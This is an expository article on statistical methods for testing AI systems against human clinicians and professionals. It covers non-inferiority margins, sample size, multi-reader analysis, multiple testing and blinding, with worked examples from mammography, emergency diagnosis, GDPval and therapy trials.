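The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading increases interval cancers by more than a fifth, and it showed that such an increase is unlikely. It didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. A ratio of 0.88 means 12% fewer of them, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, and the p-value is 0.41.

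Absolute numbers are easier to judge. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Per million women screened, that is between 700 fewer interval cancers and 280 more. The margin would have allowed about 350 more. Women who go to screening, as well as radiologists, should have a say in whether saving radiologists' time justifies that many additional interval cancers.

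The margin looks strict compared with M1. The control arm's figures imply that double reading found about 260 cancers, or 5 per 1,000 women. Even if only half of these would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, double reading prevents about 2.5 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the margin allows a loss of only a seventh of that benefit.

The trial has stronger evidence of a benefit in a secondary endpoint. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both arms. Those percentages imply that the AI arm found about 75 more cancers at screening, but it had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The rest of the additional cancers might have surfaced more than two years later or never caused any trouble. Somewhat reassuringly, the gain was in invasive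 cancers and not in those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which are more often harmless.

A larger trial could settle whether AI reduces interval cancers. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that Britain's National Health Service has begun recruiting for EDITH and will invite nearly 700,000 women. If a trial of that size had two equal arms and found the same rates as MASAI, the confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.78 to 0.99, which is just far enough below 1 to show superiority.

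### One disagreement per visit

The margin in another recent study was far looser. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026) built models to predict which diagnoses and orders, such as blood tests, clinicians would record for patients aged 65 or over. They trained one model on visits throughout a US health system and tuned a second on visits to clinicians whose colleagues rated them as good diagnosticians. Ten clinicians then reviewed 799 visits. For each visit, they saw a list from one of the models or from the patient's actual clinician, without knowing which. They marked the items they disagreed with and added any that were missing. Two sources would count as equivalent if they differed by less than one disagreement per visit.

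The lists from actual clinicians contained a median of four diagnoses and drew a median of one disagreement. A margin of one therefore let a model draw roughly twice as many disagreements as the clinicians and still count as equivalent.

Reviewers had 0.31 more disagreements per visit about diagnoses with the first model than with the clinicians, with a 90% interval from 0.09 to 0.53. (The published difference is negative, but so is the one for orders, where reviewers clearly disagreed more with the models.) The interval lies inside the margin and excludes zero, so the model was both equivalent to the clinicians and significantly worse. Over 1,000 visits, that is about 310 more disputed or missing diagnoses. The model would have failed at a margin of half a disagreement. It failed on orders even at the full margin, with 1.3 more disagreements per visit.

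Streiffer and colleagues describe their margins as prespecified, but they did not register or publish a protocol beforehand, so readers can't check this. They ran the study to decide whether the models were worth trialling in clinical practice. A loose margin can be good enough for that decision, but it can't support a claim that a model diagnoses as well as clinicians.

### A p-value labelled "noninferior"

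Some claims of non-inferiority are reported without a margin. In *Toward AI-supported US Triage of Women with Palpable Breast Lumps*, by Berg, López Aldrete and colleagues, an AI system and a radiologist judged ultrasound images of breast lumps at a Mexican hospital. The review *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, by Wadie, Zakher and colleagues (2026), lists this study as "Noninferior (P=.10)" in a table of studies that compared AI with people.

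The p-value comes from a DeLong test, which compares two areas under the curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless lump. It was 0.95 for the AI system and 0.98 for the radiologist. The test's null hypothesis is that the two areas are equal, so a p-value of 0.10 means only that the test didn't detect a difference. The p-value and the two areas imply a 95% interval for the difference (AI minus radiologist) of roughly −0.07 to +0.01. The system would therefore have shown non-inferiority with a margin of 0.10, but not with a margin of 0.05.

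The AI system looks worse in the raw counts from the same table. The radiologist flagged all 56 cancers and the AI system flagged 53. Of 702 harmless lumps, the radiologist cleared 612 and the AI system cleared 554. If we treat the lumps as independent, that gap of 8 percentage points is too large to be chance, however much their errors overlapped.

The label comes from the review, and it would be unfair to hold it against the original study, whose title describes only a step towards triage where specialists are scarce. In a press release from RSNA (2023), the radiology society that published the study, Berg argued that sending fewer women with harmless lumps to central hospitals would free resources for women with cancer. That argument is about access and would need its own comparator and margin.

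*Palpable Breast Lump Triage by Minimally Trained Operators in Mexico*, an earlier pilot of the same idea, described its software as being as accurate as specialist radiologists after the software flagged two out of two cancers. The 95% confidence interval for that sensitivity runs from 16% to 100%.

### How small losses add up

Even with well-chosen margins, quality can decline if each new system only has to be non-inferior to the last one accepted. Fleming calls this "bio-creep". Suppose doctors are right in 90% of cases, the margin is always 5 points, and every trial has 5,000 cases per arm. An AI that is right in 87% of cases would probably pass when compared with the doctors, and one that is right in 84% would probably pass when compared with that AI.

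| Comparison | Scores | Difference (95% interval) | Verdict at 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A against doctors | 87% and 90% | −3 (−4.2 to −1.8) | Non-inferior |
| System B against A | 84% and 87% | −3 (−4.4 to −1.6) | Non-inferior |
| System C against B | 81% and 84% | −3 (−4.5 to −1.5) | Non-inferior |
| System C against doctors | 81% and 90% | −9 (−10.4 to −7.6) | Worse by more than the margin |

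After three approvals, the clinic makes 19 errors per hundred cases instead of 10, even though each trial was large and honestly run. If patients without any help would be right 80% of the time, they would make 20 errors per hundred cases, so the clinic now prevents only 1 error where doctors prevented 10.

New AI models are usually better than old ones, so this slide is less likely among the most advanced models. It is more likely when a vendor repeatedly replaces its model with a smaller one that costs less to run. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose some of their skill, in which case a system tested against doctors in 2030 would have a weaker comparator than one tested in 2020.

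To avoid this problem, testers should keep comparing each new system with the doctors. If they are testing AI alone, they can reuse the doctors' stored answers. If they have to compare the new system with the last one accepted, they should subtract the losses so far from the margin. System A lost 3 of the 5 points allowed, so System B should get a margin of 2, and it would have failed at that margin.

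### Do margins license worse service?

Patients might object to having any non-inferiority margin. A hospital that adopts a non-inferior system has agreed in advance to accept a somewhat worse one, and the patients who get the extra wrong diagnoses may not be the ones who benefit from the savings.

Without a margin, an AI would have to be shown to be better than doctors. An AI exactly as good as doctors would pass that test only 2.5% of the time, however many cases it was given, so a health system with this rule would reject nearly every equal alternative, including those that are faster or reach more people. The margin is also harder to exploit than it may seem, because an AI whose true shortfall equals the margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing. Patients can also see from a stated margin how large a loss the investigators were prepared to accept, whereas a trial can find "no significant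 difference" however large the true loss is.

This reply doesn't apply to a system that is no faster, safer or easier to reach than the people it would replace. Patients have no reason to accept a margin for such a system, and its developer should have to show that it is better.

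## Sample size when humans are few and model runs are many

Once investigators have justified a margin, they can calculate how many cases they need to test an AI system against it. The standard calculation treats cases as the only source of chance variation, but in a comparison with humans, the result also depends on which people took part. Most studies include few people, because an hour of a specialist's time costs far more than another thousand answers from a model.

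### Cases needed for a given margin

A trial can fail through bad luck even if the AI system is as good as the humans. Investigators therefore choose a power, which is the probability that the trial will succeed if they have guessed the true scores correctly. When each arm has its own cases, the number per arm is

n = (zα + zβ)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂ + Δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of cases that the AI system and the humans would get right, and Δ is the non-inferiority margin, all written as fractions. The value of zα depends on the accepted risk of passing a system whose true shortfall equals the margin and is 1.96 for a one-sided risk of 2.5%. The value of zβ depends on the power and is 1.28 for 90% power.

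The formula follows from the confidence interval. A trial succeeds if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors above −Δ. In one trial out of ten, the observed difference is more than 1.28 standard errors below the true one. For 90% power, the true difference therefore has to be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors above −Δ.

If the AI system and the humans are both right in 90% of cases, the numerator is 3.24² × (0.09 + 0.09), or about 1.89. With a margin of 5 points, we divide by 0.05² and get 757 cases per arm. With a margin of 10 points, we divide by 0.1² and get 190.

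These numbers depend heavily on the guess about the true scores. If the system is right in only 88% of cases, a 5-point margin requires 2,284 cases per arm, because the true difference is then only 3 points from the margin. A team that had planned for 757 would have a 46% chance of success. (The formula also becomes unreliable when the event is very rare, as with deaths in traffic.)

### Giving both sides the same cases

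In a paired design, the humans and the AI system attempt the same cases. Each case has one of four results: both are right, both are wrong, only the AI is right, or only the human is right. If b is the number of cases that only the AI got right, c the number that only the human got right, and n the total number of cases, the observed difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n. Cases that both get right or both get wrong provide no evidence about which side is better, but they count toward n and so affect the size of the lead as a percentage.

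When the two sides are equally accurate, the number of cases needed is 3.24² × d/Δ², where d is the share of cases on which they disagree. If both are right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 18% of cases. A 5-point margin then requires 757 cases, as before, but the same 757 are used in both arms. If the two sides tend to err on the same cases and disagree on only 10%, 421 cases are enough. Investigators can estimate d from a small pilot.

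McNemar's test is the usual significance test for such data. If the two sides are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, so the test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. The statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models on 70 published diagnostic puzzles. The newer o1-preview listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 72.9% (p = 0.015). Those figures imply that o1-preview alone succeeded on 14 cases and GPT-4 alone on 3. The other 53 cases, where both models succeeded or both failed, didn't affect the p-value.

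McNemar's test applies when each side gives one right-or-wrong answer per case and the cases are independent. It can't show non-inferiority; investigators need the confidence interval for the paired difference to do that. The test also doesn't work if investigators pool ten doctors' answers on 100 cases and treat them as 1,000 pairs. Several doctors will get the same hard case wrong, and a weak doctor will get many cases wrong, so the 1,000 answers contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones.

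### Why repeated runs are no substitute

Suppose that r readers each judge the same n cases, and that a model attempts each case m times. The variance (the square of the standard error) of the difference between the model's average score and the readers' average has four parts:

| Source of variation | Contribution to the variance | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Some readers are better than others | R²/r | More readers |
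| Some cases suit the model and others suit people | C²/n | More cases |
| A reader slips on a particular case | S²/(rn) | More readers or more cases |
| The model answers the same case differently each time | M²/(nm) | More cases or more runs |

R, C, S and M are the sizes of the four kinds of variation. The number of runs appears only in the last row, so even unlimited runs would not change the first three parts.

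Suppose a model is always right on 70 of 100 cases, always wrong on 10, and right half the time on the other 20. Its expected score is 80%. With one run per case, the standard error is 4.0 points. A thousand runs per case lower it only to 3.3 points, and further runs hardly change it. An analyst who treated the 100,000 answers as independent would report a standard error of 0.13 points. Using 400 cases with one run each would lower the standard error to 2 points with far less computing.

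Krishnamachari calls the analyst's mistake pseudoreplication, and explains that a million observations from one run of an experiment are one experimental unit observed a million times. More runs do show how consistent a model is. One part of the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compares o1-preview's estimates of the probability of a disease with those of 553 medical practitioners. The model gave 100 estimates for each case, but the comparison covers only five cases.

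Having too few doctors read the cases causes the same problem. If doctors' true scores differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of two doctors has a standard error of 5/√2, or 3.5 points. The 95% interval extends about 7 points either way, however many cases the two doctors read. With 20 doctors, it extends about 2 points either way.

Even the figure of 7 points holds only if we already know how much doctors differ, and two doctors give a very poor estimate of that. If their scores had a standard deviation of 5 points and we had no other information about how much doctors differ, the standard method for small samples would give an interval of 45 points either way.

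Real readers can differ by much more than 5 points. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked at children's abdominal X-rays for a bowel that had folded into itself. They correctly cleared 55%, 87.2% and 89% of the children without the condition, and the AI model cleared 81.7%. The model was significantly better than the three radiologists together, whose overall figure was 77.1%, yet two of the three scored higher than the model. If the researchers had recruited a different person in place of the first radiologist, the model might well have lost. (It was far ahead at finding the children who did have the condition, with 81.7% against 49.7%.)

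Differences between doctors also increase the sample size needed. With a 5-point margin and 90% power, the standard error can be no larger than 5/3.24, or 1.54 points. If doctors differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, these differences alone produce a standard error of 1.58 points with ten doctors. The trial therefore needs at least 11 doctors, even with unlimited cases. If 20 doctors divide the cases among themselves, the trial needs about 1,600 cases per arm instead of 757.

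Investigators need a sample of doctors because a claim about "doctors" covers thousands of people who weren't in the study. They don't need a sample of AI systems in the same way when the claim is about one version of a model, because they can test that version itself.

### Multi-reader multi-case analysis

Radiology researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because they often need to know which of two kinds of scan lets radiologists find more disease. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several readers judge the same set of cases under two conditions, such as with and without AI. Gallas (2022) explains in an FDA tutorial that the analysis must account for variation among both readers and cases for the result to apply to other readers and cases.

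The standard analysis is the Obuchowski-Rockette method. It starts by giving each reader one score under each condition, often the area under the curve. Hillis, a statistician who has developed the method further, points out that such a score belongs to a reader's work on all the cases together. An ordinary statistical model with one row for each reader and case therefore won't do. The method instead models the score of reader j under condition i as

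θᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The overall average is μ, and τᵢ is the effect of the condition, which the researchers want to know. Rⱼ is the reader's general skill, and the term (τR)ᵢⱼ accounts for the condition helping some readers more than others. εᵢⱼ is the error from having only a sample of cases.

These errors are related because everyone judges the same cases, so an unusually hard set of cases lowers all the scores together. The method describes this with three covariances, which measure how closely two errors move together. Cov₁ is for one reader under two conditions, Cov₂ for two readers under the same condition, and Cov₃ for two readers under different conditions. Statisticians often estimate them with the jackknife, in which they leave out each case in turn and recalculate every score from the remaining cases. Scores that rise and fall together as different cases are left out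 have a high covariance.

With two conditions, the variance of the average difference between them works out as

s²/r + 2(Cov₂ − Cov₃)

where r is the number of readers and s is the standard deviation of the readers' individual differences. The first part falls as researchers add readers. It also falls to some extent as they add cases, because the readers' individual differences are themselves measured on a sample of cases. The second part falls only as they add cases. (If the estimate of Cov₂ − Cov₃ is negative, the method sets it to zero.)

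Smith, Hillis and Pesce (2023), in *MRMCaov*, the guide to their software for such studies, work through an example in which five radiologists each checked 114 patients for a tear in the aorta on two kinds of MRI display. The average area under the curve was 0.941 with one display and 0.897 with the other, a difference of 0.044. The gain for individual radiologists ranged from 0.018 to 0.100. The variance of the average difference had two almost equal parts, about 0.00022 and 0.00021. Only the first part shrinks as readers are added, so adding only readers could at best have halved the variance. By the same estimates, adding only cases could have removed about four fifths of it, because most of the first part also came from having only 114 patients.

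The same ratings gave a p-value of 0.05 when the analysis treated the five radiologists as a sample of all radiologists, and 0.02 when it treated them as the only radiologists of interest. Statisticians call the readers "random" in the first analysis and "fixed" in the second. Both analyses are valid, but the second supports a claim about only those five radiologists.

Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, used these data to plan a new study with 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05. The study would need 170 cases with six random readers and 213 with five. With three, even 2,000 cases wouldn't be enough. If the five readers were treated as fixed, 126 cases would be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any claim about readers in general, and a fixed-reader analysis for studies that can't recruit that many.

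Even when researchers test AI alone, the human average they compare it with depends on which people they choose. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer* (PI-CAI) had 62 radiologists read MRI scans from 400 cases. The AI system's area under the curve was 0.91 and the radiologists' was 0.86. The researchers had planned in advance to test for noninferiority with a margin of 0.05, then for superiority if the system passed. It passed the noninferiority test.

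There were 62 readers, so this result didn't depend on one or two unusual people. But having many readers can't make up for the wrong comparator. According to The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI*, the system failed to show non-inferiority to radiologists' readings from routine practice, where they worked with colleagues from other specialties.

### Two physicians and 76 emergency patients

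In April 2026, *Science* published the research by Brodeur and colleagues, which included a test on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The team randomly selected patients who had come to the emergency room over two weeks and then been admitted to a medical ward or intensive care. The final analysis covered 76 of them. OpenAI's o1, the older GPT-4o and two attending physicians (fully trained senior doctors) read each patient's written records at three stages and listed up to five possible diagnoses each time. Two other physicians, who had worked out the final diagnosis from the full record, graded the lists. These are the percentages of lists that contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

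| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages, with o1 leading the two physicians by about 15 points on average at each. At admission, when the records were fullest, its average lead was only about 7 points.

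To hide who had written each list, the team used software to spell out abbreviations and put every list into the same format. One grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%, so the team judged the blinding successful. But the first grader named the source correctly for 15.2% of the lists and wrongly for only about 1%, so this grader's guesses were nearly always right. Any bias would be limited to a small share of the lists, though it could matter where the gap between o1 and a physician was only a few points.

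The study supports the claim that o1 produced better lists than these two physicians at triage, for patients like those admitted at this hospital. It also refutes the claim that no language model can match any attending physician at this task, since matching one is enough to disprove it. Its support for a claim about the average physician is much weaker. At admission, o1 led one physician by 3 points and the other by 12, so the size of its lead depended on which physicians the team happened to recruit.

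At triage, o1 scored 14.5 points above the two physicians' average. If we knew from other research that such physicians' scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the choice of physicians would add an uncertainty of only 7 points either way. The lead would then probably be real, although having only 76 patients adds to the uncertainty. If we estimate the variation from the two physicians' scores alone, the interval for the average physician on these patients extends 33 points either way, and o1's score is well inside it. Both physicians were internists, so we can learn little from the study about how emergency specialists would have done.

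allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique sent to *Science* as a letter, calls o1 "equivalent" to the physicians at admission because its lead over the first one was no longer significant. But o1 was ahead of that physician by only two patients. If their errors were unrelated, the interval would run from about −10 to +15 points, which is far too wide to show equivalence.

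The letter is right that the other five experiments compared o1-preview with physicians from earlier studies. The "hundreds of physicians" in the abstract come from those experiments, several of which had very few cases. On five cases about managing patients, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. The letter objects that the scoring favours long answers, because it gave points for each suitable test or action and mostly took none away for unnecessary ones.

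On six other cases, o1-preview scored 20.2 points higher than physicians using conventional resources, with an interval from 0.4 points lower to 40.9 points higher. Brodeur and colleagues describe this as comparable performance, but write in the abstract that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments. Neither description fits, because with only six cases the model may have been far better than the physicians or no better.

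The team acknowledges that the study used only text, while doctors also see and hear their patients. They call the emergency test a proof of concept, because emergency doctors mostly decide how urgently to treat patients and where to send them, and need an exact diagnosis less often. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* quotes Arjun Manrai, a senior author, as saying that the findings don't mean "AI replaces doctors". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield says that nobody analysed which patients the model got wrong. With about 25 failures at triage, such an analysis could have found only very large differences between patient groups.

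### Many tests, many models and the best run

All these calculations assume one planned test. Suppose a company instead compares ten models with doctors, and each model's true shortfall equals the margin, so none should pass. Each has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. Models tested on the same cases tend to pass or fail together, which lowers this figure, but it usually stays well above 2.5%.

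The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. *Large multimodality model fine-tuned for detecting breast and esophageal carcinomas on CT* compared a model with two trainee radiologists, and so required a p-value below 0.025 instead of 0.05. With ten models, each test would have an error rate of 0.25%, and the sample would have to grow from 757 cases per arm to 1,204.

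The emergency study included six comparisons between o1 and a physician, two at each stage. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.008 for each. The published chart marks differences only as significant at 0.05, so readers can't tell which would meet the stricter threshold.

Whether several endpoints need a correction for multiple testing depends on the claim. If a triage system can pass by matching nurses on either urgent or routine messages, it has two chances to pass by luck, so the investigators should correct for that. If it has to match them on both, they don't need a correction, because a system that is truly inferior on one endpoint still has to pass the test on that endpoint. But requiring both reduces power. Two independent tests with 90% power each have only an 81% chance of both succeeding.

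Choosing the best run after seeing the scores is harder to detect, because the rejected runs may never appear in the paper. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will typically be about 3 points above its average, which is more than half the shortfall permitted by a 5-point margin. Reporting the best of ten prompts tried on the test cases inflates the score in the same way. Teams can avoid this by choosing the prompt and settings on separate cases, fixing the number of runs in the protocol and reporting the average of all runs.

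## Blinding graders and participants

Trials guard against bias by blinding, which means keeping people from knowing which arm a result came from. If graders mark an answer down because they know a machine wrote it, grading a thousand more answers will narrow the confidence interval, but the estimated difference will still be biased.

### Who can be blinded

Investigators can blind four groups of people, and each kind of blinding prevents a different bias.

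| Group | What they don't know | Bias this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, such as patients | Whether a person or an AI system is treating them | They feel better or worse because of what they expect from a machine |
| Human performers, such as the doctors under test | That they are competing with AI, or where the advice they get comes from | They try harder to beat the machine, or trust advice because of its source |
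| Graders | Who produced the work | They favour people or machines |
| Analysts | Which arm is A and which is B | They choose the analysis that gives the result they hoped for |

Researchers can nearly always blind the analysts, and doing so takes almost no effort. The performers are the hardest to blind, because a therapist, for example, always knows she is in the human group. Readers need to check what "double-blind" means in a given study, because the term doesn't specify which two groups were blinded.

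Investigators can at least hide from participants what kind of AI they are working with. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Rigorous and Cost-effective Clinical Trials for Artificial Intelligence Models*, had 125 clinicians at 14 medical centres diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some saw details of the model advising them, and others saw only its advice. One control group had no model. Another got advice from a model without knowing that it answered at random, which is the closest equivalent to a placebo.

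The clinicians' area under the curve was 64.45% without a model and 67.82% with the random one. Random advice contains no information about the patient, so the gain of 3.4 points came from something else. It may have been chance, or clinicians may have looked at a case again when the advice contradicted them. Gains with the real models ranged from 1.95 to 10.9 points, so some were smaller than the gain with the random model. If a trial compared assisted clinicians only with unassisted ones, readers would credit the AI with all 10.9 points of the largest gain, when about 7.5 would be fairer.

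### How style reveals the source

Even after researchers delete the names, graders may be able to tell the source from the writing style. An AI system may write longer answers than a person, with tidier headings and no spelling mistakes, while a busy doctor's notes may be full of abbreviations. Graders who use chatbots themselves will often recognise the difference.

Even if graders only occasionally recognise an AI system's work, their bias can distort the result. Suppose the AI and a professional do equally good work, and graders must choose between them. Graders recognise the AI's work in 40% of comparisons and choose the human's work in 60% of those. In the rest, they choose each equally often. The AI then wins 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 50% = 46% of comparisons and loses 54%, an 8-point deficit despite equal quality. Graders who favour AI would skew the result in the other direction.

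One remedy is to put all the work into the same format, as Brodeur's team did with the lists of diagnoses for emergency patients. This does little harm to a list of five diseases, but the layout and wording of a slide presentation or a letter to a grieving family are part of the work. If these are rewritten, graders learn which side has the better information, but a client would want to know which document is better. Rewriting can also favour one side. Software that repairs a broken layout hides a fault the client would have seen, and a language model that polishes a doctor's prose may drop an important qualification.

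Giving both sides the same template and word limit before they start avoids these problems, although it makes the task slightly artificial. If researchers have to rewrite the work afterwards, they can have other graders judge a sample of the originals. A difference in the AI's lead between the originals and the rewritten versions would show that presentation, or recognition of the source, affects the result.

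### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office work, shows how hard it is to separate style from quality. It covers 44 occupations that people do mostly on computers, in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet, a report or an engineering drawing. Tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

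The main results cover 220 tasks, five from each occupation. Other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took them over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. The number of tasks still limits the precision. The 95% interval for a model's score could extend up to 6.6 points either way, depending on how much the results varied between tasks.

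Of the seven models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI ran the test, so it is somewhat reassuring that a competitor's model came first.

Patwardhan and colleagues say in a footnote that they kept the comparisons "as blind as possible" but that graders may have recognised the models by their style. They removed the models' names from filenames but did not change the style or content of the outputs. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

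More conspicuously, over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, which were both a real defect and a clue to the source. When the researchers told the model to check its formatting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from graders no longer recognising a machine's work, but the experiment can't separate this effect from the improvement in the documents.

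Converting everything to plain text might have changed the winner. Claude did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, and GPT-5 came out ahead on tasks that called for plain text. But those tasks also tended to come from different occupations, which may partly explain GPT-5's lead on them.

### What "win or tie" means

Many readers took 47.6% to mean that the best model had nearly drawn level with professionals. But that figure includes ties, so graders preferred the human's work in the other 52.4% of comparisons. How far the model trailed depends on how many of its 47.6% were ties:

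| Share of ties | Model preferred | Human preferred | Model's deficit | Win-or-tie rate at true parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 4.8 points | 50% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 52.4% | 14.8 points | 55% |
| 20% | 27.6% | 52.4% | 24.8 points | 60% |

At true parity, graders prefer each side equally often. If t is the share of ties, each side wins (1 − t)/2 of the comparisons, so the win-or-tie rate is (1 − t)/2 + t, or 50% plus half the share of ties. A rate of 50% therefore shows parity only if there are no ties at all. Two professionals compared in this way would both score above 50% whenever graders called some ties. (The paper also says that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit its own figure of 47.6%.)

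Counting each tie as half a win solves the problem, because equal performance then gives a score of 50% however many ties there are. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately is even better.

The measure also treats all losses alike, though an employer would care much more about a report that recommends fraud than about a dull one. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic" (roughly 3% were "catastrophic"), and in 23% the new expert preferred the model's work.

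### Newer GDPval results

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the experts in 70.9% of comparisons by December 2025. Graders preferred the human's work in the other 29.1%, so the model won more often than it lost if fewer than 41.8% of comparisons were ties. This is much better evidence of parity on these tasks than the earlier figure.

Some of the 2026 results compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* gives models Elo ratings, like those used in chess, based on blind comparisons of their work. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first, with a rating of 1890, ahead of GPT-5.5. These ratings show which model tends to win, but not how often a model beats a professional.

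*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., October 2026) ran five open-weight models on the 220 public GDPval tasks and used an AI model as the grader. It compared the strongest model, GLM 5.2, with experts working alone and with experts using AI. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the experts using AI only about half as often as it did those working alone. The experts using AI were about 23% faster on average. As more professionals use AI, a win over the original GDPval experts becomes less informative about how a model compares with current practice.

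OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) also reports that larger gains on GDPval were associated with faster growth in businesses' use of its frontier models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 types of department. With so few types, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so GDPval may predict this growth fairly well or not at all.

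### Checking whether blinding worked

Researchers can test their blinding by asking graders to guess the source of each piece of work. Bang's blinding index summarises the guesses within one arm as

(correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

If graders judge 100 pieces of AI work and guess correctly for 50, incorrectly for 20 and answer "don't know" for 30, the index is 0.30. Random guessing would give 0 on average, while 1 means every guess was right and −1 means every guess was wrong. Researchers usually accept values between −0.2 and 0.2.

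The index has to be calculated separately for each arm because graders may favour one answer. A grader who calls everything AI scores 1 for the AI's work and −1 for the humans', even though the grader can't tell them apart. Graders who can tell them apart have positive scores in both arms.

*Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the index in a trial of software that screens newborns for severe brain damage. The software picks standard images from an ultrasound video and classifies the case as severe or not. Three senior radiologists reviewed 1,519 sets of images and diagnoses, which came at random from either the software or one of nine junior radiologists. For each set, they guessed the source before making their own diagnosis.

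They guessed correctly 407 times and wrongly 378 times, and were unsure the other 734 times. Lin and colleagues report an index of 0.007 for the AI arm and −0.031 for the junior radiologists. The minus sign looks like a slip or a different convention, because the second value must be +0.031 to match the total of 29 more correct guesses than wrong ones. Both indexes are close to zero whichever sign is right, so the blinding seems to have worked. It probably helped that both arms produced the same standard images and a simple diagnosis, which left little room for a personal style.

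The senior radiologists changed 5.5% of the AI's diagnoses and 20.7% of the junior radiologists', a difference of 15.2 percentage points (interval 11.9 to 18.5). Prejudice is unlikely to explain the difference, because they could hardly tell the sources apart. The AI also saved them a few seconds per case, but there was no sign that it made the final diagnoses more accurate. After their review, the diagnoses agreed with the reference standard in 97.5% of cases in the AI arm and 97.9% in the junior radiologists' arm.

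The index can be low despite some recognition, because every "don't know" moves it towards zero. In the emergency-room study by Brodeur's team, one grader was nearly always right when guessing, but guessed so rarely that the index over both arms is about 0.14, well within the usual limits. Publishing the counts along with the index would let readers see this.

If graders guess the source after judging the work, they may call it AI because they thought it was poor, and the index then measures their opinion of AI. Asking them to guess first, as Lin and colleagues did, avoids this but makes them think about the source just before they judge.

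### Limbic's trial of AI and human therapists

The British company Limbic sells AI for mental health care. Its "Limbic Layer" is software that guides a general-purpose language model through therapy. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, March 2026) describes the company's trial as randomised and double-blind.

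Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a three-arm trial of 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety. Each participant had one text session with an ordinary language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), one of the same models with the Limbic Layer, or a licensed human therapist. The therapists practised cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

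The endpoint was a score for the therapist's skill on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, given by a panel of 22 clinicians who read anonymised transcripts without knowing who had conducted the session. The company's summary doesn't specify who else was blinded, but it was probably the participants, since the therapists knew that they were human. The summary also doesn't report whether participants or raters could guess the source of the replies, perhaps from their speed or style.

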